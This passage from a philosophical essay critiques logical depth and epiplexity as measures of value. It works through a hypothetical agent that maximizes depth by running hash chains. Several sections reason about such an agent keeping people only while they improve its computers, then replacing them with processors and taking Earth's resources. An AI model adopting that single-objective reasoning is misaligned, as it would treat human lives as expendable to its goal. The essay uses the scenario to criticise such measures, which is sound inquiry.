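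However, preserving this depth does not require keeping the organisms alive, because living cells add little to the total depth once their genomes have been copied accurately. A trillion different bacterial genomes, each as long as that of *E. coli*, would take up a little over an exabyte, or about 40,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Collecting and sequencing them would be much harder than storing them.

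An archive could include much more than genomes. Bennett calculates that filming the Earth's entire surface at a resolution of a millimeter and a millisecond would produce about 10¹⁶ bits per square meter per year. He estimates that newly formed rock captures about a million times as much information in stable details, so rock could in principle hold such a record.

A film of the Earth's surface would not show what people think or remember. No existing method can copy a brain in enough detail to preserve that, so the agent has a reason to keep people until one can. But this reason may be weak for an agent that can hash on a large scale. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 80 years. The Bitcoin network performs about that many elementary steps in one second, and would take about 250 years to match the lifetimes of eight billion people. The operation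 counts for brains are upper limits on what they add to serial depth at that speed, since much of the work leaves no trace or repeats what other brains do.

Living things also keep creating depth. An agent that doesn't know where future depth will come from might preserve species for the same reason Vidal and Delahaye would keep things with no present use. But they accept that losing an old structure matters less if something else performs its function. They write that nobody misses vacuum-tube computers, because newer computers can do the same operations. If the organisms' function is to produce depth, a faster source of depth could replace them too.

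### Keeping people to build better computers

An agent that depends on people for chips and electricity has a reason to keep them alive. Under Vidal and Delahaye's third imperative, to promote whatever preserves and augments organized complexity, engineers have value for this reason even if their own work is not deep.

The agent might even postpone most of its hashing while engineers improved the machines. Vidal and Delahaye cite an estimate that computations per unit of energy have doubled about every 18 months since the 1960s. At that rate, fuel saved for 15 years would power about 1,000 times as many hashes. If each doubling took three years, it would still power 32 times as many. Meanwhile, the agent might support universities, research and stable institutions, and its behavior could resemble what Vidal and Delahaye recommend.

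This reason holds only as long as people are the best means of improving computers. Zenil says that humans may become irrelevant to the depth standard if more efficient ways of increasing depth appear. Until then, he thinks, people can keep making educated guesses about what increases it. He expects that technology may one day become much more complex than the present biosphere, and notes that biology would have had to come first. People would have been necessary for that technology, but this does not give them any further role once it exists.

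Zenil also applies the standard to a choice between saving an older adult and saving a child. The adult may already have contributed all the depth they could, so saving the child offers a better chance of increasing the total. The standard would also favor a machine over the child if the machine were likely to produce more depth. A larger population does not necessarily increase the total, since people's contributions overlap and more people might exhaust the resources that future depth depends on.

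### Hedging against shortcuts

The agent's files would be shallow if there were a shortcut for computing SHA-256. This seems to be a reason for the agent to use several sources of depth, including life, but whether doing so increases expected depth depends on the reference computer.

Suppose each of three hash functions has an independent 10% chance of having a shortcut that removes almost all of the depth. On a serial computer, 1,000 chains have an expected depth of about 900 T whether the agent uses one function for all of them or divides them among the three. Dividing them makes it less likely that the agent loses almost all of the depth, but it does not raise the average. If one function seems safer than the others, an agent that maximizes expected depth should use only that one.

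On a parallel computer, one sound chain is enough to make the output deep. The expected depth is 0.9 T with a single function and 0.999 T with one chain for each of the three functions. The agent could also apply all three functions in turn at every step of one chain. A method for skipping steps in a chain of one function would probably not work on a chain that mixes them.

Neither hedge requires organisms. Life would be a useful hedge if every hash function the agent could use had a shortcut but the history of life did not. A discovery broad enough to defeat all hash functions might affect biology too. Bennett mentions that a proof of P = PSPACE would make many apparently difficult problems, such as protein folding, exponentially easier. If hash functions alone failed, the agent could turn to lifeless processes such as rule 30 or the branching clusters that Machta describes. It could also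 keep the archive of past life, which would retain its depth without living organisms.

### Assumptions about the agent

The argument that the agent would choose hash chains would still hold if SHA-256 had a shortcut, as long as some other meaningless computation had none and the agent could run it efficiently and store suitable results. The argument would fail if all such meaningless computations had shortcuts while some meaningful ones did not.

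It also assumes an agent that strictly maximizes depth, at a fixed significance level and on a fixed reference computer. Zenil thinks the depth standard can be justified only as a general guiding principle. Someone who followed it that way could value a museum for its depth without having any reason to fill the museum with checkpoint files. Vidal and Delahaye's duty to preserve would also restrict the agent if it were a separate rule rather than just part of the total, although an accurate archive might satisfy it.

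Finally, the agent has no other values. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an agent that used all the rest for hashing would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth its share. If it cared even slightly about the planet's inhabitants, that could be reason enough to do so. An agent that maximized only the serial depth of the whole would take that share too, unless it expected the Earth's inhabitants to produce more depth with it than its processors could.

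## Conditions that might exclude pointless depth

A depth maximizer runs hash chains because depth counts every step of a computation that has no shortcut, regardless of the result's purpose. A defender of depth could add a condition to the measure. The condition would have to exclude the 32-megabyte checkpoint file and still count organisms and cultures, without assuming the values that depth was supposed to supply, since someone who already knows what is worth having doesn't need depth to find out.

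### Work that someone wanted done

Bennett's 1988 paper contains one condition that might exclude pointless depth. Vereshchagin and Shen quote a passage in which he proposes depth as "a formal measure of value". He says the value of a message is the mathematical or other work that its originator plausibly did and that its receiver no longer has to repeat.

Depth measures only the originator's work. How much the receiver saves depends on what the receiver would otherwise have done. Suppose a tide table is worth $1,000 to a harbor, which could compute one for $50. A free table saves the harbor $50. If the computation cost a million dollars, the harbor would do without, so a free table would be worth $1,000 to it. In general, a message is worth the smaller of the benefit of the result and the cost of computing it. Depth helps estimate the cost but contains no information about the benefit.

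The checkpoint file takes a lot of computation to produce and is useless to nearly everyone. The condition therefore excludes it, but only because people happen not to want it. A depth maximizer does want the file, and a copy would save it three years of hashing. To exclude the file in that case too, someone has to decide that the maximizer's wants don't count.

Organisms can also fail this test, because an undiscovered species saves nobody any work. Under the test, destroying Vidal and Delahaye's newly discovered planet full of life would be wrong only if someone had a use for it.

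### Objects that make other objects easy to compute

A less personal condition is that a deep object should help produce other deep objects. Bennett calls the halting sequence wise in this sense. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, he defines a wise object as a deep one that makes "a large and interesting family" of other deep objects quick to compute.

The checkpoint file meets the requirement of a large family. Each of its million checkpoints can be kept or replaced with the next digest in the chain, which gives 2^1,000,000 different files. On its own, each is about as deep as the original. But someone who has the original and a list of the choices can produce any of them with at most a million hash calls, which take a tenth of a second. So only the word "interesting" excludes the checkpoint file, and Bennett doesn't define that word.

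Bennett's other example, which he counts as wise, is a complete table of answers to an NP-complete problem. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Such a table would help with scheduling, circuit design and grid colorings, and there is no reason to think that the checkpoint file would. Defining "interesting" as helpful with such problems would exclude the hash chain, but it would also exclude most of what the condition was meant to keep, such as a condor's genome or a novel.

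Juedes and colleagues prove a theorem about a related idea they call weak usefulness. A decidable sequence is an infinite sequence that some program can compute bit by bit. A sequence is weakly useful if a computer that can consult it can compute, within a fixed computable time limit, more than a negligible part of all decidable sequences.

The definition of "negligible" uses a betting game in which a gambler bets at fair odds on each bit of a hidden sequence in turn. A set of decidable sequences is negligible if one program supplies, for every k, a strategy that starts with 2⁻ᵏ dollars and reaches at least one dollar on every sequence in the set. For example, the sequences a computer can produce unaided within a fixed computable time limit form a negligible set.

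The halting sequence is weakly useful because a computer that consults it can compute every decidable sequence in polynomial time. An incompressible sequence such as Chaitin's Omega is not weakly useful. Any decidable sequence that a computer can obtain from it within a given time limit could also be computed without it within some fixed longer limit, and the sequences computable within that longer limit are a negligible part of all decidable sequences. Juedes and colleagues prove that every weakly useful sequence is deep, which generalizes Bennett's result about the halting sequence.

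The theorem shows that useful sequences are deep, but it doesn't establish the converse. Its notion of usefulness is also very abstract. Any single computable betting strategy can win without limit on only a negligible set of decidable sequences, so most decidable sequences look like coin tosses to any given strategy. A sequence could qualify as useful by helping to compute an enormous number of strings that nobody wants.

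An agent also can't make a weakly useful sequence. By the theorem, every weakly useful sequence is deep, and Moser notes that computable infinite sequences are never deep in Bennett's sense, so no program can print a weakly useful one. Requiring weak usefulness would exclude the hash chain, but also every simulated culture. The definition doesn't apply to finite objects such as books and genomes.

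### Measures for observers with limited computing power

The digests in a checkpoint file look like noise to anyone without the computing resources to recompute them, and some measures of structure count them as noise. Moser describes depth as relative to a class of observers. A book of Chinese poetry looks like a random series of symbols to someone who doesn't read Chinese, but someone who does gets more out of it with further study. On this view, an object that looks random to every observer in a class is not deep for that class.

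Bennett's 2012 post mentions a measure of this kind, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named complextropy. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that efficiently generates a probability distribution in which the string looks typical under every efficient test. A short program that tosses coins is enough for a string that looks random, so coin tosses and hash digests both score close to zero.

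Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop a similar idea to estimate how much a learning system can get out of a body of data. They consider programs that assign probabilities to possible data and run within a time limit T. Describing the data X takes the bits of the program P plus the bits needed to pick out X given P's predictions. The best program P* minimizes the expected total,

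|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which is meant to measure its structure. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which is meant to measure whatever looks random to an observer limited to the same time bound.

The checkpoint file has 256 million bits, but its epiplexity is never much more than 5,000 bits for any observer. For an observer who can't make many hash calls, the best program gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1, and it may take 200 bits. For an observer who can compute the whole chain, the best program is the 5,000-bit chain program. For observers in between, the best program computes as many checkpoints as time allows and treats the rest as noise.

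Finzi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for pseudorandom generators with random seeds. The output has nearly maximal entropy and an epiplexity barely above a constant for observers limited to polynomial time. They also trained neural networks to predict the state of three elementary cellular automata after 48 steps. Rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, had little epiplexity. Rule 30, which might produce deep but meaningless strings without cryptography, had maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Rule 54, in which small patterns move and collide, had a lot of epiplexity.

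The measure also seems to do well on culture. Among the natural data tested, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games. Small photographs had the least, because over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail.

### What an agent would build to maximize epiplexity

But a pointless string can also maximize epiplexity, as the following original calculation shows. Suppose an agent draws a million random 256-bit keys and uses SHA-256 to expand each one into 1,024 random-looking bits. The resulting file is 128 megabytes and requires four million hash calls, which take less than half a second.

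Without the keys, describing the file takes 1,024 bits per key. A program that contains the keys takes 256 bits per key and prints the file almost at once. The best program for this particular file therefore contains the keys, so the file has an epiplexity of about 256 million bits, about 50,000 times that of the checkpoint file.

The observer could treat the keys as random content only if its program could recover them from the digests, because the definition requires the program to be able to calculate the probability it assigns to the file. With enough time for a million guesses per key, the program could leave out about 20 of each key's 256 bits, so the epiplexity would still be at least about 236 million bits.

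This doesn't contradict the theorem about pseudorandom generators, because that theorem averages over random seeds and the keys here are fixed. It does require assuming that SHA-256 behaves like a random function, which is a stronger assumption than Finzi and colleagues use. They start from the standard assumption that some functions are hard to invert, and prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data.

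The key file is shallow because the program that contains the keys is fast and incompressible. So replacing depth with epiplexity excludes a pointless file that takes three years to make, but gives a high score to another pointless file that takes half a second to make.

In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and measuring how much the networks learn. A network would not discover the keys, so the key file would score close to zero. An agent that maximized these estimates would make puzzles instead. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells of rule 30 and trained a network to predict the row four steps later. As they hid more cells, the network had to infer more missing information and epiplexity rose, though the computation required grew exponentially. Epiplexity also rose when they put each chess game's final position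 before its moves instead of after them.

Networks trained on the reordered games were better at judging chess positions, so the extra structure can be useful. But Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content". *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that the usual ways of estimating epiplexity don't naturally provide a low-compute signal for training a system to increase it. This makes epiplexity harder to maximize but doesn't make the maximum any less odd.

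### Choosing the observer

Epiplexity also depends on how much computing power the observer has. In another experiment with rule 54, networks with little computing power had to learn how the moving patterns behave. Above a certain level of computing power, simulating every step became the better method, and epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues suggest that natural data might also have much simpler descriptions, such as a simulation of the laws of physics, but that no physical observer would have enough computing power to use them.

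Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that simulated market data can lose their epiplexity once the observer receives the simulator's code. If epiplexity were a measure of value, the same simulated society might be valuable to an outsider and nearly worthless to the agent that wrote the program.

Choosing humans as the observers would avoid this, but Bennett wanted a standard that did not put humans at the center. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar choice explicit. One of its two definitions counts only what an agent has learned about whichever feature of its environment a benchmark specifies. That would exclude checkpoint files unless the benchmark was about them, but whoever designs the benchmark decides what is worth learning.

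### Depth as a necessary condition

Another possibility is to treat depth as necessary but not sufficient for value. Whether this excludes pointless depth depends on the other conditions. Requiring both depth and epiplexity would not help, for example, because an agent could store the checkpoint file and the key file together. The combined file would be as deep as the checkpoint file and have as much epiplexity as the key file.

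Depth may not be necessary for value either. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) argues that some highly organized objects may have low depth and high Kolmogorov complexity, because their organization lies in the information itself and not in a long computation. A diary may be an example, since it records chance details, such as whom the writer met and what the weather was like, which add little depth. The diary's language may be deep, but it survives in many other books. The details found only in the diary may be shallow, but they are probably what the writer's family would miss most if it were lost.

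### Depth as one value among several

An agent could also value depth alongside other things, such as well-being. Whether this prevents mass hashing depends on how the agent combines them. If it adds them with fixed weights, it will replace people with processors whenever the added depth outweighs the lost well-being. If it multiplies them, it has a reason to keep people well, but also to hash with whatever resources they don't need.

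Capping the amount of depth that counts works better. Once the world was deep enough, another hash chain would add no value. But the cap would have to take account of what the depth consists of, since an archive of extinct species could keep the total above the cap.

Zenil recommends a hybrid framework that uses depth as a general direction and other principles for everyday decisions. He compares it with four alternatives by how well each explains people's choices and how clear its practical guidance is.

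| Framework | Explanatory power | Normative power |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Weak | Strong |
| Minimize pain | Medium | Strong |
| Minimize entropy | Weak | Medium |
| Maximize logical depth | Medium | Weak |
| Hybrid | Strong | Strong |

These ratings are Zenil's own judgments, and the hybrid was almost certain to score well because he lets any of the other frameworks be used within it where they work better. For everyday choices, he favors principles whose consequences a person or a computer can work out step by step.

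The hybrid could reject hash chains as a waste of energy, and it would protect people and animals, since Zenil thinks most ethical frameworks should center on sentient beings. But neither judgment comes from depth, and he doesn't give a rule for cases where depth conflicts with another principle. Even if preventing pain always took priority, an agent would still be free to cover a lifeless planet with processors.

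Zenil adds that general AI should embrace only an ethical framework that people are willing to adopt. Most people would presumably refuse one that required machines to fill the solar system with checkpoint files. This condition excludes pointless depth by relying directly on human judgment.

### Promoting whatever produces more depth

Vidal and Delahaye's recursive imperative might seem to favor scientists over processors, because science makes so much later work possible. In their example, a book, a library and taxes all help preserve a theorem.

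Hashing can be pursued at the same levels. An agent can run a hash chain, copy the checkpoint file, build a data center for the copies and support a government that subsidizes power plants. Vidal and Delahaye allow people to delete data that are easy to rebuild, but the checkpoint file takes three years to rebuild, so their rule favors keeping it.

The imperative does favor some scientists. If the agent has a billion processors, an engineer who makes them all 1% faster adds as much depth as ten million more processors would. A cryptanalyst who finds a shortcut for SHA-256 is valuable too, because the agent can switch to another function before it wastes more time on shallow files. A poet or a botanist has no comparable value to the agent unless their work helps the hashing or adds more depth than processors could with the same resources. Even the engineer is valuable only until machines can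 do the job with fewer resources.

A stricter version would count a stored object only if it helped to produce further depth, but the agent could easily make the checkpoint file meet this condition. Continuing the current chain requires only the last digest, which takes up 32 bytes, so nearly all of the file would be excluded. If the agent changed the chain so that every step also used an earlier checkpoint, selected by the current digest, it would need the whole file to continue, and each new result would build on earlier ones, as Vidal and Delahaye recommend.

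### Depth as a guide to preservation

The defenders' best reply is that depth was meant to rank things that already exist and to help people decide what to preserve, not to be maximized without limit. Most of the deep things we know of were produced by natural selection or by people who wanted something, so depth is a reasonable sign that an object does something well. It is no longer a reasonable sign of this when an agent makes deep files on purpose.

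Mistakes also matter less in preservation. A 30-terabyte drive has room for more than 900,000 checkpoint files, so keeping a pointless one costs very little, whereas the extinction of a species may be permanent. Someone who preserved everything that seemed deep would save many valuable things along with some pointless ones.

The proponents' writings support this reply only in part. Bennett's examples are mostly about loss, but he also thought that a good deed increases the complexity of the universe. Vidal and Delahaye suggest that depth could serve as a descriptive value, one that helps explain why an agent values certain things but doesn't prescribe what it should value. But they also suggest using depth as a utility function, and their second imperative is to augment it. To rely on this reply, they would have to drop or limit that imperative.

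Ranking objects by depth can also go wrong when not everything can be saved. Suppose a fire threatens the last copy of a novel and the last record of a year's block headers from an abandoned cryptocurrency that was once as large as Bitcoin, and only one can be saved. The rest of human culture is safe, so only the depth that each object adds to it is at stake. By the earlier estimate, the writer's brain performed at most about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 80 years. The headers took about 10³² elementary steps, or 40 million times as many. If depth is measured on a serial reference computer, a rescuer who chose by depth would save the headers.

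On a parallel computer with enough processors, mining a year's blocks takes only about 52,600 rounds of hashing, so the novel might be deeper. But a checkpoint file would probably still be deeper than the novel at low significance, because its hash calls have to run one after another. Most people would save the novel in either case, including many who had never read it.
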